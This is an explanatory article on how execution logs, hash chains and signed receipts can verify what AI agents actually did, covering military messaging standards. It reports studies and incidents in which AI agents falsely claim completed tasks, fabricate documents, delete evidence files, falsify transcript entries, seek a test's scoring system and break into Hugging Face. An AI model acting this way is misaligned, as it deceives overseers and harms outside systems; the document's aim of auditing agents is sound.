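# Execution logs and signed receipts as evidence of what an AI agent did

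## What an execution record is and what a signature on it proves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by requesting actions from software tools. It can send messages, change database entries or pass commands to a machine, and it usually writes a report when it stops. The report may list an action as done even though the action failed, was only partly completed or never began. An execution log is a separate record of actions, written by the system that performed or received them. A receipt is a signed record of one such action. A commander or an auditor can use either one to check what happened without relying on the agent's report.

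Few agent systems produce such records in a form that outsiders can check. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system that does, found that AIOS, a research system for scheduling agents, had no audit log, and that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, had no verifiable history behind its pause function. Neither kept a tamper-evident record, which exposes later changes even if it cannot prevent them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked industry how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. In that question the agent keeps the log, but most designs give the job to other software because of how agents work.

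### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software, the runtime, does the running, and the two take turns:

1. The runtime sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool takes.
2. The model writes a structured request, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
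3. The runtime carries out the request, or passes it to a service that will, and receives a result.
4. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model requests another action, or stops and writes its answer.

A tool call is one request from the model, together with its inputs and the response. The runtime keeps looping as long as the model's replies contain requests, and exits when the model stops for any other reason. Anthropic's list of those reasons includes a length limit and a refusal as well as a finished answer, so the end of the loop is not evidence that the task is complete.

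The model writes its final answer from the whole conversation, and no step in the loop checks that answer against the tool results. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes models that invent tool calls, misstate how many items a tool returned, or present their own inferences as facts from a tool. Researchers have also tested how often agents misreport.

Even a faithful report of a tool's result can be false, because the result itself may be false. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* includes sample code for an email tool that prints the address and text on the developer's screen, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". In the guide's sample reply, the model tells the user that it has sent the email to Bob. OpenAI labels the tool as a stand-in, so the example is not misleading. But a model cannot distinguish a stand-in from a working mail system by the status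 "sent" alone, and a log that copies the tool's result would contain the same false status.

Tools sometimes report success by accident when an action has failed. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a failed action should return an error flag. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists success responses from failed tools among the faults it classifies. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 failures on ten live servers. In three of them, the text described a failure but the machine-readable fields did not, so a program that reads only those fields would have logged three successes. The sample is small, and Mehan chose harmless failures such as calls to nonexistent tools, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

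### "All complete": a headquarters example

In a hypothetical case, an agent at a military headquarters has to send three units an airspace restriction, which closes a block of sky for a set period, and move a surveillance drone to a new orbit. It makes four tool calls. The message systems of units A and C accept the restriction, but unit B's system rejects it. The drone's control station returns the status "accepted" while the drone is still flying its old orbit. The agent reports "all complete".

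The report contains no sign of the error. Unit B may send its own aircraft into the closed airspace, and an intelligence officer may conclude that a road is empty when the camera is pointing at a different road.

Staffs work from reports like this because a commander cannot watch every unit. US Army staffs keep "running estimates". The doctrine, quoted in an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, defines a running estimate as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether planned operations are supportable. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) proposes a template that carries these estimates into the common operational picture, the shared display of the situation, and puts conclusions and recommendations ahead of raw data. That order suits a busy commander, but it also means that a false "complete" from below can reach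 the commander as part of a conclusion, ahead of the data that would expose it.

AI tools are already common in the US military. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has 1.5 million users, and Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on an agent-based tool for command decisions. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that military operations demand predictability and accountability. They say accountability requires the ability to trace an AI system's output to its source, but that this is not enough because it does not supply the moral justification for acting. An execution log can help establish which actions took place, but not whether they were right.

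### Four meanings of "done"

"All complete" is ambiguous as well as false. A reader may take it to mean any of the following:

- the runtime sent the call;
- the receiving system accepted it;
- the state of that system changed;
- the intended effect occurred.

The runtime did send all four calls, so on the weakest reading the agent's report is true. The message to unit B was sent but got no further. Units A and C have the restriction in their systems, but it works only if their pilots read it and stay out. The drone's control station has accepted a command but not yet acted on it. Once it does, the drone's stored flight plan will change, but the staff wants a camera over the right road, and cloud or a lack of fuel can still prevent that.

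Web services mark some of these differences with status codes in their replies. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor in 2022, defines these codes. A server returns 201 when it has created what the request asked for, and 204 when it has carried out the request and has nothing more to send. The code 202, "Accepted", means only that the server has taken the request for processing, which may never happen. HTTP cannot send a second status code when the work finishes, so the reply should tell the caller where to check progress. If neither the agent nor the logging software checks, the record stops at "accepted", as it does for the drone command.

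*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered to a host computer. These acknowledgements were of little use to applications because the host could fail after receiving a message but before acting on it. Applications needed a reply of "I did it" or "I didn't" that only the target application could originate. For file transfers, the paper proposes a fuller check, in which the receiving program reads the new copy back from its disk, computes a checksum and returns it, and the sender compares it with the checksum of the original. The headquarters could similarly ask the control station, a few minutes later, which orbit the drone is flying, and log the response.

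Without a second check like this, the result of a failed call may not show what state the system is in. None of Mehan's 21 results showed whether the call had changed anything before it failed. Mehan's tests also left out timeouts and half-finished operations, where it matters most to know whether anything changed.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Even if the log contains the right facts, a reader still has to know who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. The designers of these systems use a few standard cryptographic tools for this.

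A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the input. Receipts usually contain hashes of a call's input and result instead of the data, which keeps the text of an order, for example, out of the log. Someone then has to keep the original data, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

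A hash alone does not protect against a forger who replaces both the record and the hash. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*) from the record *m* and the key *K*, and the checker, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) is the US standard for HMAC, the usual construction, though in 2025 NIST planned to withdraw it and replace it with a newer publication. Since checking requires *K*, anyone who can check a record can also forge one. A headquarters can use a MAC to check that its own log is intact, but a MAC cannot settle a dispute between the headquarters and unit B if both hold the key.

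To create a digital signature, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with a private key *sk*, and anyone can check it by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the matching public key *pk*. The check fails if anyone has altered *m*. Because the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature, an auditor can check a record without being able to fake one, and the signer cannot easily disown a signed record later, which NIST calls non-repudiation. Writers on agents often blur the difference between signatures and MACs. For instance, Basu's "signed" receipts carry an HMAC, which is a MAC and not a digital signature in the strict sense.

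In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a typical design, a receipt consists of an identifier, the name of the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, the time and the signature. If each receipt stands alone, someone with access to the log can delete a whole one and the rest will still verify. A hash chain ties them together by putting into each entry the hash of the entry before it:

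*h*ᵢ = H(contentᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here is a chain for the three airspace messages. The four-character hashes are invented; a SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters to write out.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restriction to unit A: accepted | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Restriction to unit B: rejected | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Restriction to unit C: accepted | b93a | 41f0 |

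Now someone changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets e25d, but entry 3 still contains b93a. Entry 3 still hashes to 41f0, the value the auditor noted earlier, so the alteration is in entry 2. If the forger replaces b93a with e25d in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes and no longer matches 41f0.

If nobody outside the forger's reach holds a note of the latest hash, the forger can recompute the chain from entry 2 onward and it will pass every check. The forger can also remove entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid shorter chain. Operators therefore sign the latest hash at intervals or deposit it with another party. For very long logs, they often arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which reduces the computation needed to check them.

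### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed exactly these bytes, but not that what they record is true. If the runtime had signed the result of OpenAI's stand-in email tool, the receipt would verify even though the email did not exist. Likewise, the time in a receipt is only what the signer's clock showed.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT in which a sound check protected bad data. A network computed a checksum for every packet on each hop between relay computers. One relay had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes, about once in every million bytes, while it copied data inside its memory, where no checksum applied. The checksums did not detect the swaps, which corrupted some of the source files of an operating system. The owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old printed listings. A signature has the same limit.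 It protects data only from the moment of signing, so it also protects any errors already there. Official standing does not make a record true either, as the errors in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed.

Missing entries are a separate problem. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines non-repudiation for agents over a chosen class of actions, such as all tool calls. For every action of that class that the agent executes, the record must contain an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the order of the session. If any of these is later changed, verification must fail and identify the altered entry. Signatures and hash chains can bind these elements and reveal changes, but they cannot ensure that every action has an entry. Completeness requires a point through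 which all the actions must pass. An action or effect that no recording system observes is a coverage gap.

*Verifiability-First Agents* claims that an agent cannot perform an undetected operation because every valid tool interaction passes through the signing software. This seems right only if the agent has no other way to act. If the headquarters agent can also run commands on its host computer, or finds a stored password for the drone's control station, it can act without leaving a receipt, and every receipt in the log will still verify.

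NIST notes that the security of a signature scheme depends on keeping the private key secret. A thief who has the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the owner's. Verifiers also need to know whose key it is, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, to use NIST's example. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a named owner. If another party generated the key pair for the owner, that party can also sign as the owner. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer, which is a concern for records that must remain reliable for decades.

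### Who could sign, and who could forge

The signer is the party whose secret key signs a receipt. There are several candidates between the model and the drone.

The agent is the weakest choice of signer. If the model can read the key, or can call a tool that signs whatever it submits, it can obtain a valid signature on "all complete" even when the work is unfinished. An outsider who plants instructions in text the agent reads can do the same. The signature would still establish what the agent claimed and when, which is of some use in an inquiry.

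A runtime's receipts are stronger evidence if it keeps the key away from the model, as Basu's does, because the agent then can't invent a call and produce a receipt for it. Whoever administers the runtime still can, and if the receipt uses a MAC, so can anyone able to check it. An agent that can run commands on the same machine might also find the key there. A runtime can directly record only what it runs itself. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and for those the customer's runtime can record only what Anthropic sent back.

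A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that can allow, refuse and record each call. The signing software in *Verifiability-First Agents* also runs between the agent and its tools. If a different office runs the gateway and guards its key, the people who run the agent cannot forge its receipts, though the gateway's administrators can. In the example, a gateway would record unit B's rejection and the control station's "accepted", which is enough to contradict the agent's report. It could not record what either system did afterwards.

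The receiving service can also sign. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes such a protocol, called Sello. Neither the agent nor the headquarters can forge the service's receipt without its key, but the service's operator has the key and may have a motive to forge one. If unit B had accepted the restriction and then lost it, it could hide the mistake with a receipt showing a rejection. A service may also sign before the action is carried out. The control station could issue a correct receipt for "accepted" while the drone stays where it is.

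Only the drone, or a sensor tracking it, can record whether it reached its new orbit. A drone with its own key could sign its position log in flight. The manufacturer or maintenance crew could forge that log if they had kept a copy of the key, and so could an enemy who captured the drone and extracted the key. Even without the key, an enemy could transmit false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone would then sign a position it had never held.

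## Tests in which agents' reports disagreed with the record

Researchers check an agent's account by giving the agent a task, keeping their own record of the run and comparing the account with that record. They have found large disagreements, but the figures depend on which tasks they set and what they recorded.

### Tasks the agent could not complete

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models tasks that they could not complete as asked. The term "upward deception" comes from research on human organisations, where subordinates sometimes keep bad news from their superiors. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ the complete record of a run and *R* the agent's final report, and let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

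Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

Since Φ has only two values, the condition holds when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone.

The benchmark has 200 tasks in eight scenarios, on subjects such as medicine, economics and law. Two models drafted the tasks, and the researchers removed any wording that pressed the agent to produce an answer or warned it against inventing one. The agents could search the web and list the files in a directory. They also had tools for reading files, but the researchers had broken many of these so that they returned error messages. Another model, GPT-5, judged the results, counting an agent as honest if it mentioned the failure or disclosed the real source of its answer.

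| Task type | Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file-reading tools fail | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| 2 | The file opens but lacks the needed information | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55%, 90% |
| 3 | The file is unreadable, but a decoy with a similar name is readable | Answering from the decoy without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90% |
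| 4 | There is no tool for downloading a document that the agent must then analyse | Hiding the failed download | 72.0% | 30%, 97.5% |
| | | Fabricating the document | 22.3% | 5%, 42.5% |
| 5 | The document to download does not exist | Hiding the failed download | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |
| | | Fabricating the document | 45.0% | 0%, 70% |

In the fabrication cases, the agent wrote a document, such as a set of medical records, and saved it under the requested file name. It then analysed its own text as if it had downloaded the file. GPT-5 has the zeros in the last two rows. It often wrote a stand-in file too, but labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this probably results from OpenAI's work against deception in that model. GPT-5 still hid 72.5% of the failed downloads in type 4, so the improvement did not carry over to similar tasks.

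The researchers told three of the worst models not to guess or simulate results and to report problems promptly. The deception rate fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi-k2. Removing a required answer format, such as multiple choice, also helped. DeepSeek's rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in the tasks where they tried this. That change is hard to make in military reporting, which relies on fixed formats, but a status form should at least have a place for "could not open the file".

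An execution log would have exposed most of these deceptions. It would contain the error from the broken reading tool and the name of the decoy file. For a fabricated document, it would show the agent writing a file without downloading one first. Type 2 is harder to detect because every call succeeds, so somebody has to read the file to see that the answer isn't in it.

Guo and colleagues chose tasks that were certain to fail, and most tests of this kind break tools or withhold information on purpose, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents give false reports in ordinary use. To estimate that, a headquarters would also need to know how often its own tools fail. If one task in a hundred failed and the agent hid 60% of the failures, six reports in a thousand would be false.

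### Tasks the agent could complete

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which nobody had sabotaged the tools. The runs came from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those, they claimed success in their closing message. These false claims occurred in 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. Advani identified them by searching for set phrases, and a hand check of 200 messages agreed with the search in 91.5% of cases.

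False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the lower share, but Advani had only one domain with such a check and could not separate its effect from other differences between the domains.

Advani also asked five language models to read the transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. Having a second model read the transcript is therefore a poor substitute for checking the database.

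The newest broad figures come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a company's payment software or a collection of mathematical proofs. The tools worked, and the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle. Most of the models ran in the software that their developers sell with them. The researchers used the recorded tool calls to check which files each agent had opened, and leniently counted a file as opened on the basis of one distinctive line from it.

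Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

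These rates reflect ordinary use more closely than those of Guo and colleagues, but they come from five scenarios that the researchers chose. An agent may be more likely to take shortcuts in a long review than when sending three messages.

Developers report the same fault in their system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in one that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of misalignment episodes. That is a share of episodes, not sessions, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports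 in the field either.

Newer models can instead understate their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents attach a progress label to each customer message and compared the labels with the state of the test environment. Excluding formatting errors, GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct in the middle of a task, but only 48% were correct once the task was complete. The wrong labels all named an earlier stage. A headquarters that relied on such labels might send an order twice.

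### A login that ended in a logout

Smyth and colleagues could expose false claims by checking calls, because the question was whether the agent had opened a file. A small test of browser agents illustrates a failure that such a check can miss. The developer asked an agent running on the model Llama-3.3-70B to log in to a practice website. Success meant that a "Logout" link had replaced the "Login" link on the page. In the failed runs, the agent took four steps:

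| Step | Call | Did the call run? | Link on the page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type the username | Yes | Login |
| 2 | Type the password | Yes | Login |
| 3 | Click the login button | Yes | Logout |
| 4 | Click the "Logout" link | Yes | Login |

The login had worked after step 3. The agent cited the "Logout" link as evidence of this, and then clicked the link. It finished by reporting that the "Login" link indicated a successful login.

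Every call ran without an error, so a program that looked only for failed calls would have marked the run as successful. A person reading the log might notice a click on "Logout", but this agent identified links by number, so a log that copied its requests would contain only "click 1". The developer's software caught the failure because it compared the final page with a condition that was set before the run and that the agent never saw.

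The Llama agent failed in this way in 34 of 89 runs, though the rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions. Two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, logged in correctly every time, but across the login and three other tasks they falsely reported success in 91 of 160 runs and never reported a failure. Mistral Small did report the problem in 18 of 20 runs when the developer cut off the session halfway through the login.

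This is weak evidence of how common the fault is. One person wrote the software and ran all the tests, and nobody can repeat the main result on the same service because the company that hosted the Llama model has withdrawn it. But the example's point about logs doesn't depend on knowing the rate.

### Checking calls and checking state

Checking calls means finding out whether each request ran and what it returned, while checking state means examining the system the requests were supposed to change to see whether it matches what the user wanted. In the headquarters example, checking the calls would reveal unit B's rejection, but only checking the state would reveal that the drone had not moved.

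A state check also has to examine the right system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory network. One researcher e-mailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so with the researcher's approval it reset the e-mail setup on its own machine, then claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

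A log of Ash's calls would contain a reset that did take place. Anyone inspecting Ash's machine would have found no working mail account, which might seem to confirm the deletion. Only the mail provider's copy showed that the deletion had not happened. Shapira and colleagues report several such cases of agents falsely claiming to have completed a task, but they were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often this happens.

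Checking the final state is not always enough either. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, a fabricated document would pass a check that looked only for a file with the right name. *EnvOpt*, a 2026 paper on training agents, gives an example in which the final state was correct but an earlier report was false. Two agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission, and the tool rejected both attempts. One agent admitted this. The other said it had delivered the clips, so a commander who relied on its message would have acted on a delivery that had not happened. Both agents later got permission and completed the delivery, so an automatic check of the final state gave them the same reward.

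An agent can also change the evidence after the event. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted code in the agents' workspace that left a marker file if an agent ran it. The code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of them, and some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run. In one trial the agent deleted the marker afterwards, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its work. In a third trial the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. An investigator who checked only the final files could therefore have missed code that ran or concluded that it ran when it hadn't. The researchers resolved these cases by matching a separate log of every file system change to the agents' commands.

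An auditor therefore needs the sequence of calls, the state of the receiving system, and sometimes the history of that state. The agent should not be able to rewrite any of these records. An investigation in the summer of 2026 tested how much outsiders can learn when they have many records but the agent could rewrite some of them.

### Records of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged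 on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators compared the transcripts with the message board to estimate how much the transcripts were missing. They took 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93 messages, and identified the likely author of six more. METR concluded that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents responsible for the messages, and a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts alone could not have supported this estimate, since a log may not show that entries are missing. The comparison could not detect activity that neither source recorded.

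Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded tool call or its result did not match what had happened. All the falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also thought it unlikely but possible that agents had altered the message board. They had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Signatures on the transcripts would not have exposed the falsified entries if the signing software had received them already falsified.

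The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data, which they could request but not retrieve themselves. They had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. To check their method, they used the exact times of 20 calls, which OpenAI retrieved. They never learned why a large group of agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

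METR relied mostly on the agents' own words for evidence of their motives. The transcripts included each model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 had apparently wanted information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring system. The chain of thought is more useful evidence than a final summary because it was not a report to a superior and the agents showed little interest in manipulating it. But it is still the agent's own account, and a log of actions cannot confirm a motive.

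The transcripts were so long that the investigators did not read most of the material themselves. They delegated much of the analysis, including the classification of those 100 agents, to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One of these analyst agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR had no evidence that the analyst agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

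Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, had its own records of it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had marked every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a dry run, meaning that the system should only simulate the action. This is better evidence of caution than a sentence in a chain of thought, because it concerns the commands themselves. Hugging Face also reported that it ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents on 13 July, and METR found the same end date in OpenAI's transcripts.

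## Signed receipts in military e-mail

Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, had a record that OpenAI's agents had not written. Military e-mail can give the sender of an order a similar record, a receipt that the recipient's software signs and sends back. *Enhanced Security Services for S/MIME* (RFC 2634; Hoffman, 1999) is the internet standard that defines these receipts for S/MIME, a common format for signed and encrypted e-mail. The "agents" in the standard are the ordinary mail programs at each end, not AI.

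### How the exchange works

Suppose the headquarters sends the airspace restriction to unit B as a signed e-mail.

1. The headquarters' mail program creates a receipt request. The request contains an identifier for the message, says which recipients should return a receipt, and lists up to 16 parties who should get it.
2. The program hashes the message and signs a block of data that contains both the hash and the request. Nobody can remove the request without breaking the signature.
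3. Unit B's program hashes the message it received, compares the result with the hash in the block, and verifies the headquarters' signature. If either check fails, it must not create a receipt.
4. If both checks succeed, the program builds a receipt, signs it with unit B's private key and returns it.
5. The headquarters' program compares the receipt with its own record of the message and verifies unit B's signature.

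Let *m* be the message, *k*₁ the headquarters' private key and *k*₂ unit B's. Leaving out version numbers and format labels, the two programs compute:

- *a* = (H(*m*), request), the block that the headquarters signs;
- *s* = Sign(*k*₁, *a*), the headquarters' signature;
- *R* = (identifier, *s*), the body of the receipt;
- *b* = (H(*R*), H(*a*), time), the block that unit B signs;
- *r* = Sign(*k*₂, *b*), unit B's signature.

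If anyone changes a word of *m*, then H(*m*) changes, and so does H(*a*), and the receipt no longer matches the message. The standard gives these names to the fields that make the tie:

| Field in the receipt | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| signedContentIdentifier | The identifier from the request | Shows which message the receipt answers |
| originatorSignatureValue | *s* | Ties the receipt to the headquarters' signature |
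| msgSigDigest | H(*a*) | Ties it to the exact message and request |
| messageDigest | H(*R*) | Ties unit B's signature to the body of the receipt |
| signingTime | The time on unit B's clock (recommended but optional) | Dates the receipt |

Matching values prove that the recipient received exactly the message the sender signed, provided the recipient's software follows the standard. Hoffman argues that they prove this without that condition, because the recipient could not have calculated them otherwise, but this is slightly too strong. Unit B's program can compute H(*a*) and copy *s* from the signature block alone, so a faulty program that skipped the first check in step 3 could sign a valid receipt for a garbled order.

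### What the headquarters can prove

In a dispute, the headquarters can give an investigator the signed message, the receipt and unit B's certificate. The investigator can confirm that someone with unit B's key acknowledged this exact restriction, down to the coordinates and times. The headquarters has to keep the whole message to make this possible. The standard allows the sender's program to keep only the hashes, which are enough to validate a receipt, but the investigator could not recover the text of the order from them.

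The request can also have receipts sent to someone other than the sender. If an AI agent wrote the message, the mail software could direct the receipts to a watch officer, who would not have to rely on the agent to forward them. The officer would need an exact copy of the message to check the receipts.

A valid receipt is evidence only that the receiving system accepted the message, which is the second of the four meanings of "done". The standard recommends that receiving software create receipts automatically, so unit B's computer could return one even if nobody was there to read the order. The receipt has no field for whether an officer opened the message, understood it or briefed the pilots.

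### Separate notices for delivery and receipt

Military messaging systems have other notices besides the signed receipt. The allied standard for these systems is ACP 123. According to Isode's *Whitepapers Messaging*, it belongs to Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States and is broadly similar to NATO's STANAG 4406. Both extend X.400, an international messaging standard from before internet e-mail became dominant. *Military Message Handling System (MMHS) over SMTP Profile* (Melnikov, Lunt and Ross, 2015), a draft that expired in 2016, lists ACP 123's services and proposes how to provide them with internet mail.

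| Service | What it tells the sender | Support in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery notification | The message reached the recipient's mail program, with the date and time | Required |
| Non-delivery notification | The system could not deliver the message in the time allowed, and why | Required |
| Receipt notification | The recipient received the message | Required |
| Non-receipt notification | The message could not be received | Required |
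| Non-repudiation of receipt | The recipient's software verified the message and signed for it, as in RFC 2634 | Optional |

The receipt notification is the closest to a read receipt in ordinary e-mail. The recipient's program must display the request prominently and let the recipient honour or reject it. A person may therefore have decided to send the notification, which does not need a signature, whereas software usually sends the signed receipt automatically.

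None of these services shows that a unit has carried out an order. In ACP 123, "action" addressees are responsible for acting on a message and "information" addressees are not, but either kind can return the same receipt. ACP 123 also lets a sender request a reply by a certain date. Melnikov and colleagues found no equivalent in internet mail and suggest putting the request in the text of the message. Unit B could then sign a reply saying that it had briefed its crews, though the headquarters would still be relying on unit B's word.

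### When no receipt arrives

If the headquarters gets no receipt from unit B, the order may not have arrived, or the receipt may have been lost on the way back. Unit B's program may have rejected the signature on the order. The standard leaves receipts to local policy, so an administrator may have turned them off. If the order went through a mailing list, the list's policy may have cancelled the request for a receipt, and the list's software does not have to tell the sender. If unit B is a ship under radio silence, it may have the order but be unable to answer. Unit B may also have read the order and withheld the receipt so that it could later deny having received it.

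Cryptographers call this last difficulty the fair-exchange problem. Two parties want to swap items, here a message and a receipt, so that either both get the other's item or neither does. S/MIME gives unit B the message first and relies on the unit's software to return the receipt. Reversing the order would let the headquarters collect a receipt and send nothing. Adding steps does not remove the problem, because one party still gets its item first and can then stop.

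A trusted third party can solve this problem. The headquarters sends the order in encrypted form, and unit B signs a receipt for the encrypted text. The headquarters then deposits the decryption key with the third party, which makes the key available to unit B and certifies that it has done so. Unit B cannot read the order before signing, and the headquarters cannot prove delivery without releasing the key. However, the third party must be trustworthy and within reach for every message. In versions that rely on it less, the two sides contact it only when an exchange breaks down, but they must still be able to reach it eventually.

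For urgent orders this remedy could be worse than the problem. The headquarters would rather get no receipt and have unit B's pilots stay out of the closed airspace than have them wait for a key.

A timeout is simpler and needs no third party. If no receipt arrives within, say, ten minutes, the headquarters sends the order again or telephones. ACP 123 has a related service for delivery, in which the sender sets a latest delivery time. If the system cannot meet that time, it cancels the message and returns a non-delivery report. A timeout does not show why no receipt arrived, however. A short limit causes unnecessary calls, and a long one delays the discovery of a failure. A unit that receives an order twice may also carry it out twice, unless it recognises the identifier.

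### The Defense Message System in use

The US military tried to provide secure messaging of this kind through the Defense Message System (DMS). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) began developing it in 1988 to replace AUTODIN, a message network dating from 1962. According to a Pentagon summary, *Defense Message System (DMS)*, the system was meant to serve more than 40,000 organisations at more than 700 sites. DMS used the Message Security Protocol, which is older than the 1999 standard. Hoffman describes the standard's receipts as similar in function to the protocol's.

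GCN's *DISA says DMS is now up to snuff* (2001) reported test scores of around 98% or better in April 2001, the month DISA issued Release 2.2. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Transition From the Automatic Digital Network to the Defense Message System* (2003) reported that the command that ran the 2001 test had found Release 2.2 unable to trace messages from writer to reader. In August 2002, DISA and the armed services sent 266,421 messages and got non-delivery notices for 18,958 of them, or 7%, compared with DISA's limit of 3%. The causes included outdated addresses, misrouting and badly configured equipment.

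The notices did not explain what had gone wrong. An Air Force command in Hawaii, responsible for nine air wings, had to call every location to find out which ones had received a message. If each of the August notices had required a five-minute call, the calls would have taken about 1,580 hours.

Staff at the US Army's Pacific command centre received delivery confirmations for messages that they later discovered had not reached the intended recipients. A false confirmation is more dangerous than a missing one because it gives staff no reason to call. The term "delivery confirmation" suggests a notice from the mail system rather than a receipt signed by the recipient, so this is not evidence that signed receipts failed.

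The Inspector General did not consider the delivery problems significant and expected Release 3.0, better guidance and more experience to resolve them. This was a forecast, because Release 3.0 was not due to become operational until the month the report came out.

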